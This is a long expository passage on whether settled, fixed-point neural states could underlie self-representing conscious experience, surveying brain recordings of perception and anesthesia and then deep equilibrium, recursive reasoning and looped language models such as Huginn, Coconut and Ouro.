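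In *Initial-state-dependent, robust, transient neural dynamics encode conscious visual perception*, Baria, Maniscalco and He (2017) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They showed 11 participants a faint striped patch for 33 to 67 milliseconds, then asked whether it tilted left or right and whether they had seen it. Participants reported seeing it on about 49% of trials. When they reported not seeing it, they still judged the tilt correctly 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so they had processed some of it unconsciously.

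Baria and colleagues treated the readings from 273 magnetic sensors as a point in a space and measured how fast the point moved. Most of their analyses used only the five dimensions that captured the most variation, but the results were similar with all 273. In slow activity, below 5 cycles per second, the point sped up sharply on seen trials. It moved fastest about 400 milliseconds after the patch appeared and returned to its usual speed at about one second. On unseen trials it sped up much less. The paths for seen and unseen trials were farthest apart at around 500 milliseconds, close to the peak in speed, while the activity was still changing.

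Another analysis supports this. Baria and colleagues trained a classifier to tell seen from unseen trials using the slow activity at one moment, then tested it at other moments. From about 200 milliseconds until about a second after the patch appeared, a classifier worked well only near the time it was trained on, which suggests that the relevant pattern kept changing. Classifiers trained on later activity worked over a long period, which may be because the brain was by then holding the person's judgment in working memory until it was time to answer.

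The classifier could also predict, better than chance, whether people would see the patch from activity as much as a second before it appeared, so the paths for seen and unseen trials started in different places. On seen trials in which people judged the tilt correctly, the paths also converged afterward, and the volume of state space they occupied shrank by about 48%, compared with 18% on correct unseen trials. Activity at a given moment therefore varied less from trial to trial even though it was changing quickly, like a train that speeds past the same point at 8:15 every day.

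Faster activity changed speed in the opposite direction. On individual seen trials, activity at 5 to 15 cycles per second slowed down between about 250 milliseconds and 1.25 seconds after the patch appeared, and activity at 15 to 30 cycles per second behaved similarly. When Baria and colleagues analyzed everything up to 30 cycles per second together, the result mostly reflected the faster activity. Schurger and colleagues may therefore have measured mostly this steadier activity, so both sets of findings could be correct. But only the strength of the faster activity helped distinguish seen from unseen trials, and only slightly, so the transient slow activity seems more closely connected with what people saw.

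Salti and colleagues (2015), in *Distinct cortical codes and temporal dynamics for conscious and unconscious percepts*, looked for brain activity that encoded the content of a perception rather than the general difference between seeing and not seeing. They briefly showed people a masked line in one of eight places and asked where it was and whether they had seen it. On seen trials, information about the line's location passed through a series of additional stages, each limited in time. On unseen trials, the series broke off and the remaining activity lingered, decaying slowly.

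But sustained activity can also accompany seeing. In *The threshold for conscious report*, van Vugt, Dagnino and colleagues trained monkeys to report whether a weak stimulus was present. Reported stimuli produced strong, sustained activity in the frontal cortex, while activity for unreported ones was weaker and soon decayed. Since the monkeys had to prepare a response, some of this activity may reflect the report rather than the experience. Activity can also stay strong for a long time while the pattern of firing changes, as in some working-memory experiments.

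The largest test of this issue, published in 2025, was an adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of rival theories agree beforehand on an experiment and on what each theory predicts. The Cogitate Consortium compared integrated information theory with global neuronal workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when a network that includes the frontal cortex broadcasts it across the brain. The 256 participants saw clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds while researchers recorded their brain activity with brain scans, magnetic sensors or electrodes inside the skull. Integrated information theory predicted that the back of the cortex would stay active and synchronized for as long as the image lasted. Workspace theory predicted a brief burst of activity in the frontal cortex when the image appeared and another when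 it vanished.

The results only partly matched each theory's predictions. Some visual areas stayed active for as long as the image lasted, but the researchers did not find the sustained synchrony that integrated information theory predicted. They also generally did not find the predicted frontal burst when the image vanished. The lasting visual activity fits a stable-state theory but is weak evidence for it. The image stayed on the screen, so the activity could have persisted because the eyes kept supplying the same input. People also saw all the images, so the experiment could not show whether unseen images would have had the same effect.

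### Stability under anesthesia

In *Loss of consciousness is associated with stabilization of cortical activity*, Solovey, Alonso and colleagues (2015) found that cortical activity in monkeys became more stable under anesthesia, which suggests that stable activity is not enough for experience. They recorded from electrodes covering one whole hemisphere of the cortex before, during and after anesthesia. For short stretches of each recording, they fitted a linear model that predicts the next state from the present one, and calculated its eigenvalues. While the monkeys were awake, many of the eigenvalues were close to 1 in size, the border between stable and unstable activity. Under anesthesia, fewer eigenvalues were close to 1, whichever drug was used, and they moved back toward 1 as the monkeys recovered.

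Alonso, Proekt and colleagues (2014) recorded people as the anesthetic propofol took effect. In *Dynamical criticality during induction of anesthesia in human ECoG recordings*, they had already reported many modes at the edge of instability while people were awake. A later study of monkeys, *Single-trial classification of awareness state during anesthesia by measuring critical dynamics*, used the stability of such modes to train classifiers to tell waking from anesthesia.

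Stability in this sense is about how quickly disturbances die away. With an eigenvalue of 0.9, less than 1% of a disturbance remains after 50 steps, but with 0.99, about 60% does. An awake brain therefore lets a new input have lasting effects, while an anesthetized brain soon returns to what it was doing. The measures in these experiments are different enough to give opposite verdicts on the same brain:

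| What "more stable" means | Where the activity was more stable |
|---|---|
| The pattern stays similar within a trial | Seen trials |
| Slow activity changes slowly within a trial | Unseen trials |
| Faster activity changes slowly within a trial | Seen trials |
| Slow activity follows a similar path on every trial | Seen trials |
| Disturbances die away quickly | Anesthesia |

This removes much of the apparent conflict between Schurger's result and Solovey's. A pattern produced by a stimulus can last longer in a brain near the edge of instability, because the pattern is a disturbance that fades slowly there. The two results still don't match perfectly, since an eigenvalue near 1 in size can also belong to an oscillation, and the pattern would then keep changing as it faded.

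Models differ on how anesthetics affect the stability of the resting state, so a researcher's conclusion can depend on the model as well as on the brain. In *Anesthetic action on the transmission delay between cortex and thalamus*, propofol makes the waking resting state less stable, which fits the idea that the brain switches to a different state. This could be compatible with greater stability under anesthesia if the waking state becomes unstable and the new state is more stable than the old one. *Cortical connectivity, local dynamics and stability correlates of global conscious states* uses another measure for xenon anesthesia. It fits a model of the whole cortex to each second of recording and counts the directions in which small deviations would grow.

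Still, Solovey's result is awkward for the fixed-point proposal. If the fitted models are roughly accurate, the anesthetized cortex returns to equilibrium faster than the waking cortex, so it should come closer to satisfying x = f(x) after a disturbance. As with the pendulum, a defender could add a further condition, such as communication between distant areas, but the absence of that condition would then explain the loss of consciousness.

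### A trajectory that maps to itself

If experience needs activity to change, an exact fixed point is the wrong candidate, because nothing changes there. A defender of the proposal could say that the whole path maps to itself, rather than any single state on it. A set of states S maps to itself if f(S) = S, so that updating every state in S gives exactly the states in S again. The sign-reversed unit's cycle is an example, since an update only swaps its two states.

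A path with a beginning fails this test. Updating every state in the run 0.1, 0.1974, 0.3754, ... gives 0.1974, 0.3754, ..., which no longer includes 0.1. Extending the path backward forever fixes this. The state before 0.1 would have been about 0.0502, the one before that about 0.0251, and earlier states lie closer and closer to 0. This complete path, from the unstable fixed point to the stable one, maps to itself. A flash of light changes the brain's map and starts a path at a particular moment, so the path the brain takes after the flash does not map to itself.

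The repair also makes the proposal more permissive. Any complete path of any deterministic system maps to itself, including the fall of a pendulum that has always been tipping away from its upright balance. A pendulum would therefore no longer have to come to rest to represent itself. A network also occupies only one state at a time, so no process in it could take the whole set as its input and use it.

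A same-order theorist could instead adopt a version of Kriegel's view in which a conscious state is an event that lasts for some time, and a later part of it represents an earlier part. Baria and colleagues found that the path activity takes depends on where it starts, so later activity carries information about earlier activity. To represent the earlier activity, the later activity would also have to serve as a record that other processes could use and that could be wrong. It could do this even if the path never returned to any of its earlier states.

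## Deep equilibrium models

One part of an experience can represent an earlier part only if some trace of the earlier part survives. Deep equilibrium models, a kind of artificial neural network, keep no such trace because their designers wanted the final state without the steps that lead to it.

Most modern networks are stacks of layers, each of which transforms the output of the layer below. Some use the same weights in every layer and perform about as well. Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019), in *Deep Equilibrium Models*, observed that the activity in such a stack tends to change less from each layer to the next, as if it were approaching a fixed point. They proposed replacing the stack with a single equation for that point:

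z* = f(z*, x)

Here f is one layer, x is the input, such as a passage of text, and z* is the settled state, which a decoder turns into an output such as the next word. (This is the equation x = f(x) again, with z as the name for the state and the input written separately.)

A program finds z* by solving f(z, x) − z = 0 with a root-finder, an algorithm that searches for the point where a function equals zero. Bai and colleagues used Broyden's method, which estimates from earlier attempts how f(z, x) − z changes with z, then tries the value of z that should make it zero according to that estimate.

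The equation can have one solution, several or none. It has exactly one if f is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two states closer together by at least some fixed factor. As *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) states, repeated updates then converge to the solution from any starting state. In *Monotone operator equilibrium networks* (2020), Winston and Kolter guarantee a unique solution with a less demanding restriction on the weights. For a single unit with z = tanh(wz + x), any weight w below 1 is enough, even −5. With w = −5 and x = 0.5, the only solution is about 0.083, but repeated updates starting from 0 soon alternate between values close to 1 and −1. The guarantee requires some margin between the weights and the limit. *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks* (2026) examines whether that margin survives rounding the weights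 to save memory.

### A unit with an input

Take the unit z = tanh(0.5z + x) with the input x held at 0.5. The slope of this map is never more than 0.5, so each update at least halves the distance between any two states. Here are its first six updates from three starting values:

| Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.000 | 0.462 | 0.624 | 0.671 | 0.683 | 0.687 |
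| 0 | 0.462 | 0.624 | 0.671 | 0.683 | 0.687 | 0.688 |
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.707 | 0.693 | 0.689 | 0.688 | 0.688 |

All three runs approach the same fixed point, about 0.688. Anyone who knows the update map can recover the input from this value. Taking the inverse hyperbolic tangent of both sides of the equation gives artanh z* − 0.5z* = x, and here 0.844 − 0.344 = 0.5. The left side increases with z*, so each fixed point belongs to exactly one input.

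Once the unit settles, its state carries no information about where it started, how many updates it took or which states it passed through. After four updates the starting value still makes a small difference, since a unit that started low is at 0.683 or below and one that started at 1 is at 0.689, but further updates erase that difference. The settled state of the unit with the map tanh(2x), by contrast, carried one bit about its start.

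All the information this state carries about itself is therefore also information about its input. If the input is equally likely to be any of 1,000 values, the settled state has an entropy of about 10 bits. That entropy is the state's information about itself, and the same 10 bits identify the input.

However, the value 0.688 doesn't identify the input without the map. A unit with a feedback weight of 0.2 and an input of 0.706 also settles at 0.688. So does a unit with a weight of 0 and an input of 0.844, which has no feedback and computes tanh(0.844). The input and the map together determine the settled state, so a process that used the state to get information about the input would have to be suited to the map, as a trained model's decoder is.

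### Fixed points without feedback

A program can find 0.688 without running the unit, that is, without feeding an output of the map back in as the next state. The map gives 0.635 at z = 0.5 and 0.704 at z = 0.75. The first output is higher than its input and the second is lower, so the solution lies between 0.5 and 0.75. Repeatedly testing the midpoint of the remaining range narrows it to 0.688.

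Root-finders can also reach fixed points that the network itself would leave. Newton's method estimates where a function crosses zero by following its slope. When used to find a fixed point of the map tanh(2x), it goes from 0.1 to −0.006 and then almost exactly to 0, the unstable fixed point that the unit moves away from. Similarly, Bai and colleagues found that a deep stack of identical transformer layers could oscillate around a fixed point that Broyden's method reached easily.

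So a state can be a fixed point without any history of feedback. A defender of the fixed-point proposal can reply that it requires no such history, only that f would return the same state if it ran. That is a fair reading of z* = f(z*, x). But once the root-finder has finished, the decoder reads the state and the program doesn't need to apply f again. The program could even have looked the state up in a table. The defender is left with a fact about what f would do, which is much less than the working loop that made recurrent networks look promising to a same-order theorist.

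### Training through the equation

To train a network, a program works out how a small change in each weight would affect the error. In a stack it traces the effect back through the layers, which normally means storing every layer's activity, so the memory it needs grows with the number of layers. Implicit differentiation avoids this. If a weight w changes slightly, z* has to change in such a way that the two sides of the equation stay equal. Differentiating both sides and rearranging gives

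dz*/dw = (I − J)⁻¹ ∂f/∂w

where J is the Jacobian of f at z* and I is the identity matrix. A program can compute the right side from the settled state, the input and the weights, whatever route it took to the settled state.

The same formula gives the effect of the input on the settled value. In the one-unit example, ∂f/∂x is 1 − z*², or 0.527, and J is half of that, 0.263. The settled value should therefore rise by 0.527/(1 − 0.263), or about 0.715, per unit of input. Raising the input from 0.50 to 0.51 moves the settled value from 0.688 to 0.695, as predicted.

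Bai and colleagues reduced the memory needed for training by up to 88% in this way. On a large collection of text, one deep equilibrium model used 2.7 gigabytes, compared with 8.5 for a comparable transformer, and predicted the text about equally well. However, it took 2.8 times as long to train as an 18-layer transformer.

In *Stabilizing Equilibrium Models by Jacobian Regularization*, Bai, Koltun and Kolter (2021) described more serious problems. Fixed points get harder to find as training proceeds, and by the end a model can need more than three times as many steps as it did early on. Engineers therefore cap the number of steps, so the decoder may receive a state that is not close to a fixed point. One language model had a perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, of 24.0 with 30 steps and 29.2 with 12. Moving one normalization operation within the layer was enough to make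 training diverge. A penalty on the size of the Jacobian lowered the 12-step perplexity to 24.9, though Bai and colleagues acknowledge that it reduces the instability without eliminating it.

The model still predicted text when stopped early, but less well. So if its states represent the text at all, they evidently start doing so before the residual reaches zero.

### The dispute over reasoning models

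In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (June 2025) used the mathematics of deep equilibrium models to train a small network on puzzles. The network's fast part updates several times and approaches an equilibrium, then its slow part updates once, which gives the fast part a new equilibrium to approach. Wang and colleagues restarted the fast part this way because a recurrent network that settles too soon does little further computation. With 27 million parameters and about 1,000 training examples, the model solved 55% of the puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard Sudokus.

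Wang and colleagues simplified its training by approximating the matrix (I − J)⁻¹. This matrix equals I + J + J² + ... if the terms shrink fast enough, and the team kept only the first term. They justified this one-step gradient by assuming that the network had reached a fixed point.

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, doubted that the network had reached a fixed point. In the experiments it made only four updates before the program applied the one-step gradient. Even in a longer run that Wang and colleagues had shown as evidence of convergence, the residuals stayed well above zero. Jolicoeur-Martineau's alternative, the Tiny Recursive Model, does not assume a fixed point and traces the error back through a full round of updates. This raised its accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme to 87.4%, from 56.5% with the one-step gradient. Replacing the updates with a solver for deep equilibrium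 models slowed training and lowered accuracy on new puzzles, so Jolicoeur-Martineau concluded that converging to a fixed point is "not essential".

The jump to 87.4% is limited evidence about fixed points, because a more accurate gradient could help whether or not the network settles. In the one-unit example, the shortcut gives 0.527 instead of 0.715 even at an exact fixed point. The trial with the solver is more relevant, but Jolicoeur-Martineau reports it in a few sentences among ideas that failed.

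*Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (Ren and Liu, 2026) examines the trained Hierarchical Reasoning Model. On very hard puzzles, the model kept the right answer once it had found it. On puzzles with only one row or one cell left to fill, it stayed stable only about 75% of the time, and it sometimes reached the correct solution and then changed it to a wrong one. Ren and Liu attribute this to training on hard puzzles alone, and adding easier ones removed the problem.

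Ren and Liu also found several fixed points for the same puzzle, some of them with wrong answers. A state that started near a wrong fixed point moved to it and could stay there permanently. In one case, they counted how often digits repeated within rows, columns and boxes. The count was at a shallow minimum at the wrong fixed point, so it rose slightly on the way to the correct one before falling to zero. To give the model more chances to avoid wrong fixed points, they presented each puzzle with its digits relabeled in different ways, ran ten saved versions of the model and took a vote. Together with the easier training puzzles, this raised accuracy from 55.0% to 96.9%.

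### Attractor Models and Equilibrium Reasoners

Two papers from May 2026 made fixed points the aim of training. *Solve the Loop* (Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) introduced Attractor Models, in which a transformer proposes an output and a second, usually smaller network refines it until further refinement barely changes it. Its 770-million-parameter language model reached a perplexity of 12.09, compared with 13.08 for an ordinary transformer of the same size.

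On puzzles, the benefit depended on the size of the network. With 27 million parameters, an Attractor Model solved 91.4% of Sudoku-Extreme and 93.1% of Maze-Hard, a set of large mazes, while a Tiny Recursive Model enlarged to the same size solved no puzzles in either set. With 7 million parameters, the Tiny Recursive Model did better, solving 74.7% and 85.3%, compared with 54.3% and 46.7% for the Attractor Model. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad suggest that solving for a fixed point keeps training from failing in larger networks, which would make it useful for training but not show that reasoning requires it.

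After training, the transformer in their language models produced a first proposal so close to the fixed point that removing the solver hardly affected the predictions. They call this effect equilibrium internalization. The transformer doesn't loop through its layers, so it got near the other network's fixed point in a single pass.

The refining network normally receives the proposal at every step. In another experiment, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad supplied it only as the starting state. The share of tokens that converged fell from 99.7% to 12.4%, and perplexity rose from 34.05 to 51.92. They explain that the fixed point can then stop depending on the proposal. Similarly, the unit in the one-unit example settles to a value that depends on its constant input but not on its starting state.

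Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026), in *Equilibrium Reasoners*, took a network of the Tiny Recursive kind and tried to make its stable states correspond to solutions. They trained it from random starting states and added a little noise to each update, so that more starting states would lead to the right answer. They tested these Equilibrium Reasoners (EqR) on Sudoku-Extreme and on Maze-Unique, whose mazes have only one shortest path:

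| Model | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Unique |
|---|---|---|
| 64 separate layers, no repeated updates | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 84.8% | 44.9% |
| EqR, 16 rounds of updates | 86.4% | 82.2% |
| EqR, 64 rounds | 93.0% | 88.9% |
| EqR, 64 rounds from each of 128 starting states | 99.8% | 93.0% |

In the last row, the answer comes from the run that settled most completely. Choosing that run works because of the training. In the original Tiny Recursive Model, the most settled run was often stuck at a wrong answer, and choosing it could do worse than taking a vote among the runs. Huang and colleagues say that a low residual near a false attractor "certifies convergence, not correctness".

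Huang and colleagues take a middle position in the 2025 dispute. They accept that the residual need not reach zero, and they count small regions and repeating sets of states as attractors, along with exact fixed points.

*Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (Park and Rusch, 2026) supports this caution. It reports that the states of such models often oscillate, cycle or drift, and that the Hierarchical Reasoning Model spirals as it nears a solution. Suppressing an oscillation too early made another model less accurate, so the motion may be part of the computation. Park and Rusch also designed a network in which rotating each token's state in a certain way does not affect the part that does the reasoning. The full state can keep rotating after that part has settled, so it is a fixed point only if rotated versions count as the same state.

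### The puzzle, the solution or the state itself

Suppose an Equilibrium Reasoner settles on the correct solution to a Sudoku. Its state carries information about both the puzzle, which is an input at every update, and the solution. In Shannon's sense, the information about the solution adds nothing to the information about the puzzle, because a proper Sudoku has exactly one solution. The unsolved grid in a newspaper carries the same information, but nobody would call it a representation of the finished grid.

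The difference is that the decoder reads a digit for each cell from the settled state, and training adjusted the weights according to whether those digits were right. On accounts that base content on a state's function or on the systems that use it, the state therefore represents the solution, for example that a certain cell contains a 7. It can be wrong about the solution, as Ren and Liu's false fixed points are. It can also be wrong about the puzzle itself, because the output includes the digits given at the start, and nothing in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's design forces the output to preserve them.

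None of this gives a reason to think that the state also represents itself. Right and wrong answers can both be fixed points, as stored patterns and mixtures are in a Hopfield network. It was unclear what a Hopfield mixture was supposed to represent, but anyone can check a completed Sudoku grid, and a wrong answer is a mistake only about the Sudoku.

Parts can be consistent with one another without being about one another. A defender might argue from consistency anyway, because the digits in a correct grid all fit together and the network settles when its parts do the same. But the network can also settle on a grid that breaks the rules, and a grid can satisfy every rule and still be the solution to a different puzzle.

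The equation also gives no reason to prefer same-order theory to higher-order theory. Bai and colleagues proved that if one deep equilibrium model takes another's settled state as its input, a single larger model can compute both states. A state and a separate state that monitors it can therefore satisfy the same kind of equation as one state with two parts. If Kriegel is right that a real process must integrate the two parts, satisfying z* = f(z*, x) does not show whether that process has occurred.

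The Tiny Recursive Model offers a better candidate for a state in which one part represents another. One part of its state holds the current answer, and the other holds what Jolicoeur-Martineau compares to a chain of reasoning, without which the model would have no record of how it reached that answer. Each update to the reasoning part uses the current answer, and the reasoning part is then used to revise that answer. If some pattern in the reasoning part indicated that a digit in the current answer was doubtful, the model would be representing part of its own state. That representation could be mistaken, and it would help determine what the model changed. Merging the two parts lowered accuracy from 87.4% to 71.9%, so the division is useful, but this doesn't show what the reasoning part represents. Any such pattern would guide revision only while the answer was still changing, because at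 a fixed point there would be nothing left to revise.

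## Language models that iterate on a latent state

Looped language models apply the same block of layers to their hidden state several times before they output a token, so each pass takes in what the previous pass produced. The same kind of feedback made recurrent networks look promising to a same-order theorist. Such feedback can be missing when a root-finder computes the fixed point, because a root-finder doesn't have to run the loop that the equation describes.

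### Recurrent depth

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, introduced Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters that takes its name from a raven in Norse mythology. It has three groups of layers. The prelude (two layers) turns the text into a list of numbers for each token, the core (four layers) is the part that loops, and the coda (two layers) turns the final state into probabilities for the next token:

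e = P(x)

s₀ = random noise

s_i = R(e, s_{i−1}) for i = 1, ..., r

p = C(s_r)

Here x is the text, P, R and C are the prelude, core and coda, s is the state, and r is the number of loops. The core receives e again on every loop, which engineers call input injection. Geiping and colleagues compare this to gradient descent, which finds a function's lowest point by repeatedly stepping downhill. Each step depends on the function's data as well as the current position.

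With 32 loops, a token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, although the model has only eight. Training used a random number of loops, averaging 32, and propagated errors back through only the last eight loops. The trained model solved up to 42% of the problems in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems, with 32 loops per token, and none with one loop.

Geiping and colleagues also started the loop from different random states and found that the state followed similar paths each time. The endpoint therefore depends on the text and hardly at all on the starting state, as in the one-unit equilibrium model with a constant input.

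In one of their failed training runs, the core learned early on to ignore the incoming state, and the model predicted text equally well with one loop or 32. If a core ignores its incoming state completely, it produces the same output on every loop, so the state satisfies s = R(e, s) from the first loop on. A state can therefore be fed back into the core and satisfy this equation without having any effect on the next state.

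### Continuous thoughts

An ordinary language model also feeds its output back in. Its output layer uses the last hidden state to pick a word, which becomes the next input. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes Coconut, short for Chain of Continuous Thought, which skips the step of picking a word and feeds GPT-2's last hidden state directly back in as the next input. A marker after the question switches the model into this latent mode, and another switches it back to words. Most of the experiments used a fixed number of these "continuous thoughts".

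Training began with examples that spelled out every step of reasoning. Each later stage replaced one more of the written steps, starting from the first, with continuous thoughts. The loss covered only the reasoning and answer that remained in words, so a continuous thought didn't have to restate the step it replaced, as long as it helped the model predict what came next.

Hao and colleagues tested the model on questions that describe a network of logical relations between concepts, which the model has to find a path through. Accuracy rose with the number of continuous thoughts and exceeded that of a model trained to write out its reasoning. When they made the model switch to words partway through, they found that a continuous thought could encode several possible next steps at once, so the model didn't have to choose one path early. *Reinforcement Learning for Latent-Space Thinking in LLMs*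 (2025) notes that the method improved logical reasoning but did worse than written reasoning in mathematics.

Each continuous thought in Coconut takes up a new position after the question and can draw on all the earlier ones through attention. The whole state therefore keeps growing, so the chain does not repeatedly apply one map to one state. The program also doesn't run until the thoughts stop changing, and two identical thoughts in a row would probably mean that the search had stalled. Coconut therefore has feedback but no fixed point, unlike the unfolded chain of seven units, which had a fixed point even though it had no feedback.

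### Which models settle

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran Huginn and three other looped models (Parcae, Retrofitted Llama and Ouro) for 128 loops on 256 GSM8K problems. Parcae has a similar design to Huginn. Retrofitted Llama is an ordinary Llama model whose middle layers researchers turned into a loop after its original training. Ouro loops all of its layers and receives the text only as its starting state.

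For each layer l and loop r, Blayney and colleagues measured

‖h_{l,r} − h_{l,128}‖

which is the distance between the layer's output on that loop and its output on loop 128. This distance is always zero at loop 128, so the test is how soon it becomes small.

| Model | Layers in the loop | Usual number of loops in training | Input injection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 4 | 32 | Yes | Settles quickly |
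| Retrofitted Llama | 6 | 32 | Yes | Settles quickly |
| Parcae (770 million parameters) | 6 | 8 | Yes | Settles quickly |
| Ouro (1.4 billion parameters) | 24 | 4 | No | Keeps drifting |

Ouro's residual from one loop to the next also falls to a low level. This doesn't contradict the result, because a state can have a low residual and still drift without approaching a fixed point. For example, if a state moves by 1, then 1/2, then 1/3 and so on, always in the same direction, its steps shrink toward zero, but it has traveled 5.4 units after 128 steps and 7.5 after 1,000, and it never converges.

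Input injection seems to explain much of the difference. Blayney and colleagues built 12-layer models with random weights, so that training could not affect the result. Most designs settled with injection, but none did without it. Ouro's arrangement of normalization, the operation that rescales the state, was unstable even with injection. In one design without injection, the state kept growing but its direction barely changed, so comparing only directions would have suggested that it had settled.

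They partly explain this by writing the update as

x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Be + (nonlinear part)

where the matrix A carries the old state forward and B brings in the text. If we leave out the nonlinear part, the state converges only if the spectral radius of A is below 1. Without injection, A simply copies the state, so its spectral radius is exactly 1 and nothing in the linear part makes a deviation shrink. With injection, A was well below 1 in the trained models: 0.48 in retrofitted Llama, and 0.45 and 0.52 in two other models converted in the same way. If A were the whole story, a spectral radius of 0.48 would eventually halve any deviation on each loop. But the nonlinear part could enlarge deviations, so these figures don't prove that the models are stable. Huginn's figure is 0.24, but Blayney and colleagues caution that the equation does not apply to Huginn, because it normalizes the state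 at every layer.

They also tested stability directly by training small Parcae-style models in which a single number replaced A. When that number was 0.25, the models predicted text just as well when they ran for many more loops than in training. When it was 1, the state kept growing and predictions got worse.

### Cycles within a loop

A state that stays the same from one loop to the next can still change from layer to layer within a loop. Suppose a loop has two layers, the first of which halves the state and adds 1, while the second halves it. A state of 2/3 becomes 4/3 after the first layer and 2/3 again after the second.

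Blayney and colleagues prove that each layer in a settled loop has its own fixed point. For two layers, B₁ and B₂, the proof is short. If B₂(B₁(x)) = x, then applying B₁ to both sides gives B₁(B₂(y)) = y, where y = B₁(x). So y is a fixed point of the loop that starts at the second layer. In the trained models these fixed points usually differed, and the state went around the same closed path on every loop. For each token, a settled Huginn therefore has four states that a full loop maps to themselves, one after each core layer, and the fixed-point proposal gives no reason to prefer any of them. (This is the problem of choosing a time step again, now in a working language model.)

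The layers' behavior repeats along with the state. In an ordinary transformer, some layers mainly move information between tokens, and later ones mainly refine the prediction. Each loop of retrofitted Llama goes through a very similar sequence. Blayney and colleagues measured how much each layer mixed information between tokens and found a correlation of 0.89 between retrofitted Llama and an ordinary Llama model. The correlation was 0.81 between Parcae and a matching model without loops, and 0.47 between Ouro and Llama. Huginn did not follow the pattern. In the models that do, a settled loop roughly repeats an ordinary model's computation.

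The states of a few tokens never settle. Geiping and colleagues plotted some that moved in orbits, including the state of the "3" in a problem about a 3-egg omelette. They also found "sliders", whose states drifted steadily in one direction. Blayney and colleagues checked every token in the GSM8K test set and found that only about 0.02% did not settle in Huginn. The figure rose to 0.14% when the problem followed a long description of Huginn's character as a careful thinker, which Geiping and colleagues had used for their plots of orbits. Replacing that description with meaningless padding gave 0.05%, so its length alone doesn't explain the increase. Blayney and colleagues chose their detection thresholds by eye and warn that the exact percentages depend on them, but such tokens were rare at every setting they tried.

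### When more loops make answers worse

Whether a model's latent state settles affects how well the model works when it runs more loops than it did in training. Yang, Han and colleagues found that Ouro's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 75% with four loops to 58% with eight (*Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, 2026).

They studied the problem in small models that loop a single layer to add four-digit numbers. The result depended on where the layer normalized the state. In some designs the state grew on every loop until the answers failed. In others it stayed bounded and settled at a point that gave poor answers. A loop can therefore settle without completing the reasoning, although Yang and colleagues describe a fixed point as the completion of the reasoning process.

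The proposed remedy, STARS, uses the Jacobian during training to estimate how much one more loop would stretch a small deviation in a random direction, and penalizes that stretching. This is a rough way to keep the spectral radius low. STARS also varies the number of loops at random, so that the penalty applies at many points along the path. An apparently simpler method, penalizing the distance between successive states, had almost no effect.

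With STARS, the addition model settled quickly and stayed at 100% accuracy however long it ran. The results for Ouro on GSM8K were more mixed:

| Version of Ouro | 2 loops | 4 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.9% | 75.2% | 58.2% |
| Further training without STARS | 76.0% | 80.1% | 60.1% |
| Further training with STARS | 75.9% | 82.0% | 74.5% |

Most of the improvement at four loops came from the further training, since the version without STARS gained nearly as much. At eight loops, STARS clearly helps, although accuracy is still more than seven points below its peak.

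### Replacing the path with its endpoint

If a state has settled, the program may be able to discard the steps that led to it. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, using models of up to 1.6 billion parameters that follow Huginn's general design, with a two-layer core. Huang also led the work on Equilibrium Reasoners.

They first measured when each token settled, counting a token as settled once its state changed by less than 2% on every later loop. In a model with 100 million parameters, trained with five loops on average, the typical token settled at loop 7, but some took much longer. When a token settled was only weakly correlated with its position in the text (rank correlation 0.14). A later token sometimes settled before an earlier one, even though attention makes the later token depend on the earlier one.

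The test of whether the endpoint could replace the path concerned the models' memory for earlier tokens. A transformer stores the keys and values of the tokens it has processed so that later tokens can attend to them. A looped model computes new keys and values on every loop, so five loops through two layers produce ten sets, plus one each for the prelude and coda. Huang and colleagues kept only the last loop's sets, which reduced the total from 12 to four. Here are the GSM8K results for three models with 1.6 billion parameters, all running five loops:

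| Loops in training | Keys and values from every loop | From the last loop only |
|---|---|---|
| Always five | 50.6% | 21.2% |
| Random, five on average | 44.1% | 47.6% |
| Random, with the probabilities adjusted during training | 50.3% | 47.9% |

The model that always ran five loops in training lost more than half its accuracy. The other two were trained at many depths, including ones at which the state had nearly stopped changing, and for them the last loop was a good substitute for all five. Huang and colleagues report the same contrast between existing models, with Huginn tolerating this kind of sharing while Ouro's accuracy collapses.

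They then trained a second network, the student, to predict the state that the original model, the teacher, would reach after five loops. The student makes this prediction from the prelude's output in a single pass through two layers. The teacher then runs one loop from the predicted state to produce the keys and values. The system uses this shortcut only while reading the prompt, and the teacher still runs all five loops for each token of its answer.

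At 1.6 billion parameters, the student cut the time for reading a batch of prompts of about 8,000 tokens each from 1.48 seconds to 0.83, a 1.79-fold speedup. But GSM8K accuracy fell from 47.9% to 32.9%, and the average on seven other tasks fell by 4.5 points. Stopping the teacher after two loops took almost the same time and gave 33.1% on GSM8K. The student started as a copy of the teacher's core, so running the two together also took two passes through layers of the same kind. On the other tasks the student did slightly better than the two-loop teacher, so it had learned something about the state the loops lead to. The student only approximates that settled state, and the approximation got worse as the models got larger.

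### The reflexive reading

Each state in a looped language model affects the next one more directly than a state found by a root-finder does. Huginn's core takes its own last output as input, and except in the failed training run, that output affects its next step. Coconut feeds its hidden state back into the model without converting it to words. Converting it would discard most of the information, since one word from GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 conveys at most 16 bits, while the hidden state is a list of hundreds of numbers.

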